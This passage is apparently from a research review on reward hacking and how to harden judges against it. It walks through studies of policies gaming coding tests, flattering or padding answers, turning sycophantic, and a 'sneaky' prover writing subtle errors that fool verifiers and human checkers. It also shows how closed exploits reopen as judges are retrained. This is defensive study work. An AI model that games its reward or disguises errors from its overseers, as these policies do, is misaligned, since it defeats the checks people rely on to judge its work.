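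### Detecting exploits from the judge's activations

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) add a detector to the judge without changing the judge itself. They call the attacker the Hacker and the detector the Auditor. The Auditor, a network with 25 to 50 million parameters, takes as input the activations from which the judge computes its score and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good.

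In the first stage, the judge stays fixed while the Hacker and the Auditor train against each other. The Hacker's objective is

r(y) + 0.5 ln A(y) − 0.1 × KL.

An answer loses only 0.05 if the Auditor gives it a 90% probability of being genuine, but 2.3 if the Auditor gives it a 1% probability. The Hacker therefore learns to write answers that score highly and that the Auditor rates as likely to be genuine. The researchers train the Auditor on a selection of the Hacker's answers and on human-preferred answers, which they checked against measures of quality for each task.

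That selection is necessary because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good. For each prompt, the researchers compare the Hacker's answer with a pair of answers that people have already ranked. They compute

suspicion = (1 − C) × G.

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures how closely the direction in which the Hacker's activations differ from the rejected answer's matches the direction in which the preferred answer's do. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker answers score 1, 2 and 4, then G = 2. The suspicion is then 0.2 if C = 0.9 and 1.8 if C = 0.1. So the formula picks out answers that score far above the preferred answer and whose activations shift in a different direction.

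In the second stage, a new policy trains with the reward

r(y) × A(y)^γ,

where γ sets how severely the Auditor lowers suspect rewards. It was 2 for flattery and length and 3 for coding. In one test, the average value of A was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. At γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula needs positive scores to work. Multiplying a negative score by a small number brings it closer to zero and so raises it, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

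### Retraining compared with detection

Beigi and colleagues compared several methods on three tasks. In the first, a coding task, a policy could solve a problem or game the visible tests. The second measured sycophancy, which here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. The third measured the length of summaries. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

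| Training signal | Gamed the coding tests | Solved new coding tasks | Sycophancy | Summary length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 3.8% | 31.6% | 34.1% | 142 |
| Plain judge | 56.9% | 37.1% | 67.6% | 341 |
| Average of several judges | 40.6% | 36.5% | 49.8% | 219 |
| Judge retrained with Adv-RM | 36.4% | 37.3% | 47.6% | 198 |
| Judge retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 32.3% | 36.8% | 43.1% | 184 |
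| Plain judge with the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% | 36.4% | 157 |

Reinforcement learning against the plain judge raised test gaming by 53 points. Adv-RM prevented 39% of that increase, retraining on the Hacker's outputs prevented 46%, and the Auditor prevented 73%. Even with the Auditor, the policy gamed the tests almost five times as often as it had before training. The ranking was the same for the other two policy models.

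Beigi and colleagues argue that Adv-RM is weak against exploits that look like ordinary text because its two judges learned the same biases from the same data and so do not disagree. The results fit this explanation, since retraining worked better with outputs from the Hacker, whose search does not depend on disagreement.

They also say that a retrained judge is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually "route around", whereas the Auditor keeps checking throughout training. Their evidence is the remaining gap between the last two rows of the table, which shows that the Auditor worked better but not why. The Auditor is an additional network with a narrower task than the judge's. It trained over many updates against a Hacker that kept adapting to it, and it learned from preferred answers that the researchers had checked. Any of these could produce the gap. To show that policies route around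 a retrained judge, the researchers would have to find that new exploits had replaced the old ones.

The Auditor could have the same weakness, because it is frozen during the second stage. Multiplying the frozen judge's score by the frozen Auditor's gives a single fixed scoring rule, which a policy can also learn to exploit. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to resist exploitation because ordinary policy training puts less pressure on it than the Hacker did. That is plausible for a short run, but they did not test it directly by training a new Hacker against the finished system.

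### Error rates and transfer between kinds of exploit

Among high-scoring answers, the Auditor wrongly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of genuine ones, depending on the task, and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploits. The share of exploits it misses could grow during policy training if the missed exploits have something in common.

Beigi and colleagues also report a less favorable result for coding, an AUC of 0.84. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with the reported coding error rates, 5.6% and 5.2%, would have an AUC of at least 0.89, so the two results must come from different sets of answers. The Auditor may therefore do considerably worse on some answers than its error rates suggest.

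Because the researchers used C to help choose the Auditor's training examples, the Auditor might have learned only to recognize that direction in the activations. They tested this on genuine answers with unusually low values of C and exploits with high ones. The average AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so the Auditor had learned more than this shortcut.

The transfer results give some evidence on whether different exploits share causes. In another set of experiments, training a Hacker only to game coding tests also raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised test gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The Auditor's protection also transferred, but unevenly. Plain training raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 72.4%, while an Auditor trained only on length kept it at 42.1%, preventing 84% of the increase. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced test gaming only from 61.3% to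 48.2%, preventing 23% of the increase.

One round of retraining may therefore fix several stylistic exploits, but a different kind of task probably needs its own examples. A value judge would score many kinds of outcome, and no one knows which of its errors would behave like length and sycophancy and which like test gaming. Beigi and colleagues also list exploits that their method may miss, including those that follow the direction of human preference and those that come from mistakes in the preference data. Such mistakes include flaws in people's stated opinions that they would give up on reflection.

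A judge's activations contain more information than its final score, so a detector can find exploits that the score misses. *HARVE* (Chen, 2026) uses this extra information without training another network. A reward model usually computes its score by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the results. HARVE finds directions in which the activations of exploits differ from those of good answers, then removes the part of the weights that lies along them. If the weights were (3, 4) and the exploits differed only in the first activation, the new weights would be (0, 4). Chen reports that this outperformed retraining baselines across eight reward models and preserved the models' general ability. The edit needs only a few examples of exploits, but it also discards any useful information that lies in the same directions.

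### Judges of single reasoning steps

In mathematics, a judge can score every step of a solution, which gives an attacker many chances to fool it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains such a judge against a generator that rewrites correct steps to make them wrong. The generator gets a reward of 1 if a wrong step fools the judge, 0 if the judge catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The judge gets 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. An automatic checker compares each rewritten step with a reference solution, for example by testing whether two formulas are equivalent, so the labels do not depend on another language model.

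The generator's errors became subtler during training. In one problem, a six-sided die has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd numbers. Later, it correctly found that the chance is 2/6 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one, but averaged them equally to get 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the answer is 2/9.

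The trained judge then guided other language models as they solved problems, checking each step and asking for another attempt when necessary. Juneja and colleagues report that this raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the best judge trained on fixed data, with a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of exam problems unlike the training data. A simple average of the results they list gives smaller gains, about 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench.

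The judge also worked as a training signal. A 12-billion-parameter policy solved 76.8% of a set of mathematics problems before training. Training with rewards for correct final answers raised this to 80.0%, and training with the adversarially trained judge raised it to 86.8%. On JEEBench, the figures were 43.2%, 48.2% and 58.6%. These accuracies were measured at the end of training, so they don't show how much further the policy could have trained before its true score fell.

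The judge still accepted some solutions that used theorems without checking their conditions, such as one that applied a rule for alternating series to a series whose signs do not alternate from term to term. Juneja and colleagues think the generator struggled to produce this kind of mistake, so the judge had little chance to learn to catch it. They also found that a larger generator improved the results more than a larger judge did, which suggests that the variety of the generator's errors limits what retraining can fix.

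They also prove that a version of this game, with penalties for moving away from the starting models, converges to an equilibrium. The proof treats each player's strategy as a probability distribution that training can adjust freely, and they do not claim that training a neural network finds that equilibrium. The proof also needs a condition on how the two players' objectives interact, because the penalties make each player's own objective well behaved, but that is not enough if one player's gains depend strongly on what the other does. Even if the game did converge, the judge would be a best response only to the errors the generator produces, and the theorem does not cover any others.

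### Attacks missing from the training data

Testing a hardened judge on an attack left out of its training shows whether the repair generalizes. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran this test on reward models and search-ranking models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They combined four kinds of training, three of which altered the text with simple misspellings and word changes, word swaps chosen using the judge's own weights, or inserted unrelated sentences. The fourth altered the numerical representation of the words. They held out a fifth kind of change for testing, in which a language model proposes word swaps that fit the context.

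For the swaps and misspellings, the attacker made up to 512 edits to an answer that people had rejected, stopping if the judge scored it above the preferred one. For inserted sentences, the attack succeeded if adding a random sentence raised a good answer's score at all.

| Attack on the reward model | Included in training | Success before | Success after | Average edits before | Average edits after |
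|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and word changes | Yes | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Swaps guided by the judge's weights | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps that fit the context | No | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted sentences | Yes | 2.3% | 0.03% | – | – |

The attack left out of training still succeeded almost every time, though it needed 1.7 times as many edits as before retraining. The two attacks included in training that were quite similar to it needed at least 2.8 times as many. Those two increases are understated because the researchers counted each failed attempt as 512 edits. Retraining did generalize to the held-out attack, but mostly by slowing it down, and it might help even less against a very different attack.

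The success rates depend on how many edits the attacker may try. Tamber and colleagues set a large limit because the same judges could look misleadingly robust under a smaller one. With a limit of 60 edits, for instance, an attack that typically needed 49 before hardening and 83 afterward would have gone from usually succeeding to usually failing, even though it still worked with more edits.

Successful sentence insertions came much closer to disappearing, but they were rare to begin with, and the test used random sentences rather than searching for the most effective ones. For the reward model, training on inserted sentences also gave some protection against the swaps. Training only on disturbed word representations tended to make reward models slightly more vulnerable to inserted sentences as the training became stronger.

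The hardened judges also produced somewhat better policies. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against each kind of judge and used another language model to compare the results. With the smaller KL penalty, the policy trained on the medium-strength hardened judge won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6%. With the larger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. It also stayed closer to the starting policy. These gains are modest but statistically significant. They do not show whether the hardened judge prevents a decline in a longer run, and the model making the comparisons may share some of the judges' errors.

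### New attackers against repaired judges

The most direct test is to repair a judge and then train a new policy against it, without giving that policy any information about the old exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports one such experiment. The researchers turned a list of behaviors that a policy had exploited, along with examples, into about 15,000 preference pairs. They added these to roughly 30,000 original pairs, trained a new judge on the combined set, and began policy training again.

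The new policy exploited the new judge too. Its score on MindEval, the study's separate measure of quality, rose and then fell while its score from the judge kept rising. The same happened with the original judge. Most of the new policy's exploits differed from the earlier ones, so the retraining seems to have worked against many of the exploits it targeted. The two judges had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs, so that measure did not show that the new judge could still be exploited.

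This is the clearest evidence in these studies that policies find new exploits after a judge is retrained, though it comes from a single round of retraining. The new exploits may have been fewer or harder to find, and later rounds might eventually eliminate them. The result is also compatible with Adv-RM's, because Bukharin and colleagues stopped one particular attack and made ordinary training last longer, but did not show that a policy could never exploit their final judge.

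*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) repeats the attack after each repair, but with a different kind of judge. The judge scores answers against a written list of criteria, and each repair adds criteria. After the first repair, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). A second repair then addressed those exploits. The honest answer scored highest on 0.1% of the affected tasks before any repair and on 33% at the end. The starting figure is low because an attack had already succeeded on these tasks.

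Repeated repair made the rubrics more useful, even though the attacker still found exploits in most of them. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 53.3%, and from 37.0% to 42.7% on difficult tasks, when the researchers added rounds in which the attacker tried again. Under a standard that required no exploits, these rubrics would fail despite the improvement.

Longer runs exist only in settings that are less like a value judge. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations in which a model looks for loopholes in a set of rules, and new rules then close the loopholes it found. In five of these simulations, extended from 10 rounds to 100, the number of loopholes kept growing until the last round. In the drug-patent and credit-card simulations, later outputs often used the same underlying trick while appearing to comply with the new rules. The paper attributes this to many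 patches addressing the visible form of an exploit instead of what made it work. In most of the simulations, however, the best scores came early, so later loopholes did not usually earn more than earlier ones.

Each of these attackers searches a limited set of outputs, and a judge may have exploits well outside it. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that searching beyond normal language could produce meaningless text that highly ranked reward models scored above good answers. They did not test a judge after retraining it on such text.

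On current evidence, retraining reduces the exploits that the attacker can find, sometimes greatly, and partly protects against similar ones. Other kinds of exploit remain, and a new policy can find them. For retraining to keep working over many rounds, exploits would have to become harder to find faster than policies get better at searching. In Tamber and colleagues' held-out test, one hardening step raised the number of edits an attack needed by 70%. If every later round did the same against new attacks, ten rounds would raise it about 200-fold, but if the gains applied only to attacks already used in training, a new attack would need hardly any more edits than before. None of these studies ran enough rounds with enough different attackers to tell which is closer to the truth.

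## Experiments: alternating updates, drift and forgetting

Alternating training uses the policy itself to find the judge's errors, rather than a dedicated attacker that searches for them separately from policy training. In each round, developers retrain the judge on labeled samples of the policy's current outputs. Each new judge is therefore fairly accurate on recent outputs, but its accuracy on older ones depends largely on which data the developers keep.

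### How a closed exploit reopens

Drift, a change in what the judge rewards, begins with the training data. An untrained policy writes many kinds of answer, and labels on them teach the judge many distinctions. After training, the policy writes mostly the kinds that scored well, so the new data cover less. Training on preference pairs adds to the problem. Suppose the judge's score is a weighted sum of features of the answer, r(y) = w₁x₁(y) + w₂x₂(y) + …. A pair in which people preferred A to B changes each weight w_j in proportion to

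(1 − P) × (x_j(A) − x_j(B)),

where P is again the probability the judge gave to that preference. If all the policy's answers now share a feature, the difference is zero and the pair carries no information about it. A judge trained only on such pairs can score current answers correctly while nothing in its data constrains how it scores answers the policy has stopped writing.

Forgetting occurs when the judge then gets worse at scoring those older answers. Suppose a judge gives an honest answer 1.0, adds 1.0 for padding, and adds 0.8 for flattering the reader. In each round, the policy produces whichever kind of answer scores highest. People correctly label that kind as worse than the honest answer, and the developers retrain a fresh copy of the original judge, which subtracts 1.0 for the exploit it was shown.

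| Judge facing the policy | Honest answer | Padded answer | Flattering answer | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: original judge | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Padding |
| Round 2: retrained on round 1's pairs | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | Flattery |
| Round 3: retrained on round 2's pairs only | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | Padding again |
| Round 3, if retrained on both sets | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Honest answers |

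Every label was correct, and each judge fixed the error it was trained to fix. Padding works again in round three because the second set of pairs contains no padded answers. The same cycle occurs in the two-exploit game, but this judge has enough capacity to guard against both exploits if its training data include both.

Continuing to train the old judge instead of a fresh copy doesn't guarantee protection against old exploits. Suppose the round-two judge keeps its weights, −1.0 for length and 0.8 for flattery, and the honest answers in the new pairs happen to be long while the flattering ones are short. Training on each pair then raises the weight on length and lowers the weight on flattery by the same amount. Once both have moved by 1.9, the judge gives the correct preference a probability of 88%. But its weight on length is now 0.9, so padding raises an answer's score again.

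### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this loop for four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of instructions used to simulate training on human preferences. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied both the labels and the true score. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and the researchers trained a new judge from the same starting checkpoint. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

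They varied three things between runs.

| Choice in each round | Options |
|---|---|
| Data for the new judge | Latest round only; all rounds together; a sample from every round, with the total held constant |
| Reward for the policy | Newest judge; mean or minimum of all judges so far; one judge whose weights are the average of all judges' weights |
| Policy's starting point | Original model; last round's trained policy; a blend of last round's starting and final weights |

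Keeping all the data worked best, mainly when the policy had moved 50 to 200 nats from the original model. Beyond about 200 nats, the true score of a policy trained against the first round's judge collapsed to below zero. In the fourth round, true scores stayed positive at those distances regardless of which data the judge had trained on.

The accumulated set's advantage doesn't by itself show that a judge needs its old data, because by round four that set held four times as many pairs as the others. The constant-size sample covers every round without growing, so it tests the effect of old data separately from the effect of more data. It only slightly outperformed using the latest round alone. Wolf and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to volume, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that more data reduces overoptimization. So forgetting was probably mild here. A single first round with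 4,000 pairs would have been a useful comparison.

With the 70-million-parameter judges, combining old judges by averaging their scores or weights gave no significant gain over using the newest judge. With the 160-million-parameter judges, taking the mean or minimum score worked much better, and by round four both came close to the judge trained on accumulated data. The larger judges may have learned more from each round's data, which would leave more for a combination to preserve.

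Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most robust choice. When the researchers instead continued training the previous policy, it overoptimized again in round two and never recovered, and its average true score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. They attribute this to a loss of entropy, meaning that the policy's outputs had become less varied. Such a policy also supplies poor data for the next judge, which learns little from pairs of nearly identical answers. Blending old and new weights brought steady improvement, especially with larger judges, but it did not fix runs that had overoptimized badly. A better judge may not repair a policy that an earlier judge has damaged. Restarting avoids this problem but discards any useful progress the policy had made.

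Overoptimization lessened over the rounds because each new judge had been trained on outputs like those the previous policy had reached, which brought its scores on such outputs closer to the gold model's. Each further round therefore had less to correct, and most methods stopped improving noticeably after the third. Gains also shrink from round to round in Gao and colleagues' estimate for alternating training, but that estimate assumes the policy continues from one round to the next. The best runs here restarted the policy, so they match the estimate only loosely.

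Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design. Wolf and colleagues could see this partly because they compared the full distributions of the judge's and the gold model's scores, not just the averages. In every round, the two distributions came closer as the policy approached outputs like those in the judge's data, then separated again as the policy moved further away. Retraining enlarged the region where the judge was reliable, but a policy that kept optimizing could still leave it. The test was also limited to four rounds and small models, with labels that were correct by definition.

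### Whether the loop must settle

Wolf and colleagues connect the loop to performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they are later tested on. A judge is performatively stable if training a policy against it, and then retraining the judge on that policy's outputs, gives back the same judge. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges quickly to a unique stable judge if the judge's loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the judge causes only a small change in what the policy writes.

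Reinforcement learning generally violates the last condition. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and score 1.00 and 1.01. The best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 50.2% of the time with a KL penalty of λ = 1, and 99.995% of the time with λ = 0.001. If retraining swaps the two scores, the policy with λ = 1 hardly changes, while the policy with λ = 0.001 switches almost entirely to the other answer. A stronger KL penalty should therefore make the loop more likely to settle, though it also limits how much the policy can improve.

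A loop may settle on a bad policy. In the one-number example of alignment collapse, the loop is stable by this standard because retraining the judge changes nothing, but the policy's output is worthless.

### OpenAI's "sneaky" prover

An older experiment had more rounds and much larger models. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted Anil and colleagues' prover-verifier game to grade-school mathematics. Both players came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the verifier, which acts as the judge, was usually much smaller than the prover. The problems had known answers, so a program could check whether each solution was correct.

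In each round, the researchers first trained a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, then trained a prover against it. The verifier's training data contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, drawn from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The researchers instructed the prover at random to be either "helpful" and write correct solutions that the verifier would score highly, or "sneaky" and write incorrect solutions that it would score highly. Both models returned to their initial weights at the start of each round. Only the mixture of solutions in the verifier's data carried over, and its size stayed constant.

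The reward that worked best compared each solution with others in its batch. A solution that the verifier scored below the batch average received −1. A solution scored above the average received the difference if its correctness matched the assigned role, and minus the difference if it did not. This preserved the incentive to be convincing in both roles.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing errors. The prover's two roles shared one set of weights, so interference between them might have caused the slowdown. To check, the researchers trained separate attackers with three kinds of reward, and these also took longer to succeed against later verifiers. When the verifier had 1% of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after the initial one. A verifier with 0.1% remained exploitable by two of the three attacks until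 round four.

The sneaky prover's remaining successes also became subtler. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single wrong step in an otherwise sound solution. In a pilot study, people given a minute per solution caught fewer of the later ones, although the researchers warn that its design was flawed. If the pattern holds, the exploits that still work after many rounds are also the hardest for people to label.

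Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary training against a value judge, with no roles and the verifier's score as the prover's only reward. Each round of training continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, and solutions from throughout the run were then added to the next verifier's training data. Overoptimization generally took longer to appear in later rounds. Verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute benefited most, and the larger ones among them needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer overoptimize within 8,000 steps. This result is some of the best evidence that the need for patching can end, at least for one kind of attack and a fixed budget. Resistance to the other kinds of attack improved only sometimes.

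When the verifier had 0.01% of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily reproduce the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, though they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. The second result might matter for value judges, since developers may want a judge about as capable as the policy.

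They also saw a form of drift under a different reward, which put the assigned role ahead of being convincing. The sneaky prover succeeded faster from round one to round three, and only from round five did it start to take longer. The researchers think the two roles had developed distinct styles, so the verifier could separate good solutions from bad ones without checking the mathematics. In support of this, a very small classifier could tell the two roles' solutions apart throughout training under that reward, but did hardly better than chance by the last round under the better reward. A judge may likewise learn whatever feature most easily separates the latest good outputs from the latest bad ones, and the next policy might drop that feature without losing anything.

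The verifiers always trained on solutions from earlier provers, and the researchers tuned how many came from each round. They report no run without this replay, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on replay.

### Judges that change at every step

More recent methods update the judge alongside the policy instead of in a few large rounds. They use an anchor, something outside the loop, to limit how far the judge can drift.

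*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge on mathematics problems with known answers. The judge has 1.5 billion parameters and receives the reference answer with each solution it scores. At every training step, a program that compares final answers picks one of the policy's solutions that it accepts as correct. An assistant model rewrites that solution to reach a wrong answer, the program checks that the new answer is wrong, and the judge trains to score the original above the rewrite. The program misses many correct solutions (204 of 549 in one test), usually because of unfamiliar formatting, but 96% of the solutions it accepts are correct. It is therefore better suited to choosing good examples than to scoring every solution.

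| Training signal | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Answer-checking program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen judge | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Judge updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The averages cover five sets of mathematics problems. For the first model's frozen judge, the paper reports 38.9%, but its five scores average 29.2%. On one of the five sets, accuracy under the frozen judge fell abruptly around step 120 as that judge's rewards jumped to nearly 1.0, while the updated judge's rewards stayed around 0.5. Updating clearly prevented a collapse, but the result beat the simple program by only half a point, so the anchor may explain most of the result. The judge never trained on the policy's exploits, since the assistant wrote all the incorrect solutions.

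*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the score with a critic that points to one likely mistake, such as a false statement in a biography or a test case on which a program will fail. An external validator then checks the claim, using Wikipedia for biographies. If the mistake is real, the critic earns the reward, and otherwise the policy does. The validator also confirms that the disputed statement appears in the text, so the critic cannot earn a reward by inventing it.

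An 8-billion-parameter policy raised its share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact resulted in 86.7% correct facts and required 5.7 times as many checks. The researchers also compared critics using a smaller policy.

| Critic and validator | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
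| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Validator replaced with random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

The frozen critic did slightly better on the headline measure because the policy had learned to state fewer facts. Training the critic alongside the policy only partly removed this incentive. The biographies contained almost four more correct facts than under the frozen critic, but also more errors. On programming tasks, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the updated critic's stayed above 39%. The final gain on one programming benchmark was small, 93.3% against 92.1%.

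The last row shows that the anchor matters. With random verdicts, the critic and the policy still adapted to each other, but the share of correct facts ended slightly below where it started.

Real data can serve as an anchor where no single answer is correct. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a policy to accompany a live melody with chords. The original reward, for harmonic fit, led the policy to repeat a few simple chords, and a KL penalty was not enough to stop this. They added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policy's chords from those in a music dataset, and rewarded the policy with −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the chords are real.

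A discriminator that improves too quickly leaves the policy with no useful signal, so after a warm-up of 200 steps, they updated it only when the policy's average reward from it over the last three updates exceeded 1. That corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so the discriminator learned only after the policy had largely caught up with it. They report more varied and better-fitting accompaniment, including in a study with 12 expert musicians.

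Of these anchors, only real data has an obvious counterpart for a value judge, namely records of outcomes that people have approved of. A discriminator trained on these records would reward outcomes similar to the ones in them, but past approval may differ a good deal from idealized approval. Reference answers and validators would help check the factual claims in a proposed outcome, but not whether people would endorse it on reflection.

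### Remedies for forgetting

Accumulating all the data has the best evidence of any remedy, because Wolf and colleagues compared it directly with the alternatives. In small experiments by Gauthier and colleagues, keeping every past output also reduced the collapse considerably. However, each new judge has to train on more data than the last. If each round adds one unit of data, training ten judges on everything so far takes 55 units in total, compared with 10 when each judge trains only on its own round.

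Replaying a sample of old data takes less compute. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replay as a simple and effective remedy for forgetting in language models generally, and combines stored examples with new ones generated by the original model. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), which also did not test judges, one method of choosing adversarial examples worked best with about one original example for every four adversarial ones. The direct evidence for judges is the small advantage that Wolf and colleagues found for sampling from every round.

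Developers could also replay past attackers by having old policies write new outputs for the current judge to learn from. Kirchner and colleagues effectively did this but did not measure its benefit separately. Wolf and colleagues considered it unnecessary because it takes more resources and yields much the same kind of data. Letting old policies resume training against the new judge would be a stronger test, because they could adapt to it. None of these studies reports that experiment.

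Averaging past judges has mixed results, and the three-round example suggests why. The judge retrained in round one scores the padded answer 0.0, and the judge retrained in round two scores it 2.0. The mean is 1.0, the same as for the honest answer, so padding is no longer punished. Taking the minimum instead gives both exploits 0.0. This works here because each judge still penalizes the exploit it was retrained against and neither underrates the honest answer. Real judges fail in both ways.

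A slowly averaged judge, which moves only a small step towards each newly trained one, is a plausible remedy but untested in these experiments. If the round-two judge in the example moves a tenth of the way towards the round-three judge at each update, flattery stops raising the score at the sixth update and padding starts raising it again at the seventh. Slow averaging gives developers time to notice that an old exploit is returning, but without old data it only delays the return.

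Retraining from scratch prevents damage from accumulating in the judge's weights. It also erases every patch that isn't covered by the new training data, so it depends on one of the data remedies. Wolf and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues, and Bukharin and colleagues retrained this way, but none compared it with continued training. Hong and colleagues continued training one judge, and its accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed within half a point of 89.7%. This suggests that the judge kept its general ability, but the benchmark didn't test it on a collection of exploits that had fooled earlier versions.

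Penalizing a model for moving away from an earlier version can also limit forgetting. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), a language model being trained also had to evaluate its own actions by following instructions. In every run it eventually lost that ability and its score collapsed to zero. Penalizing divergence from the original model prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but the extra training brought little further improvement. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found that the usual KL penalty does not prevent forgetting, because it compares a model's behavior only on its current task. They reduced forgetting in models that handle images and text by penalizing changes in behavior on earlier tasks instead. The equivalent for a judge would be to penalize changes in its scores for old exploits, but nobody in these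 studies tried this.

Developers could easily measure forgetting after each round by giving the new judge every exploit found so far and counting how many it again scores above an honest answer. In the three-round example, that count would be one out of two just before round three, early enough to add the old pairs back. The studies of alternating training measured true scores, new attacks or general accuracy, but none reported this count, so estimates of how quickly real judges forget still rest largely on inference.

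## Experiments: training on perturbed internal activations

Relabeling and alternating training both need some model to write an exploit before the judge can learn from it. Latent adversarial training instead trains the judge to withstand the worst disturbance of its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, without needing a policy to find a text that would cause the disturbance. The Auditor that Beigi and colleagues trained and the edited scoring layer that Chen tested also work on activations, but both need examples of exploits.

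Activations are also easier to search than text because they vary continuously, so the search can follow a gradient, whereas text changes in discrete steps. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) add that a network's inner layers represent its input in a more compressed and abstract form, so a failure that is hard to trigger with text may be easier to trigger by perturbing activations. They use the perturbations to stand in for inputs that the developers failed to foresee, and do not expect anyone to tamper with a deployed model's activations.

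### The objective and one training step

Split the judge at a chosen layer. The first part, f, turns an answer into activations, and the second part, g, turns the activations into a score. For a reward model and a pair in which people preferred A to B, the objective would be

min over the judge's weights, max over δ_A and δ_B, of −ln P(A over B),

averaged over all pairs. Here P comes from the scores g(f(A) + δ_A) and g(f(B) + δ_B), and neither disturbance may be longer than ε.

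Each training step runs the judge on a pair and records the activations at the chosen layer. An inner search then starts from a small disturbance and repeatedly moves it a little in the direction that raises the loss fastest, shrinking it back to length ε whenever it grows longer. After several moves, the outer update holds the disturbances fixed and adjusts the judge's weights to lower the loss on the disturbed activations. Developers usually add the loss on undisturbed activations so that the judge doesn't get worse at normal answers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical recipe for chat models: 16 search moves, a maximum length of 6.0, disturbances at the word embeddings and three deeper layers, and four weight updates per search.

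A judge with only two activations shows what this training changes. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of them, and the preferred answer exceeds the rejected one by 2 on the first activation and by 0.1 on the second. The worst disturbance of length ε lowers the preferred answer's score by ε times the length of the weight vector and raises the rejected answer's score by the same amount. With ε = 0.4, two judges that do equally well on the original pair can do very differently on the disturbed pair.

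| Judge's weights | Score gap | Score gap after the worst disturbance | Loss after the worst disturbance | Points gained by raising the second activation by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.63 | 1.06 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0 |

Training therefore moves the judge towards the second set of weights. A policy that later learned to raise the second activation would gain nothing, even though nobody had seen the exploit.

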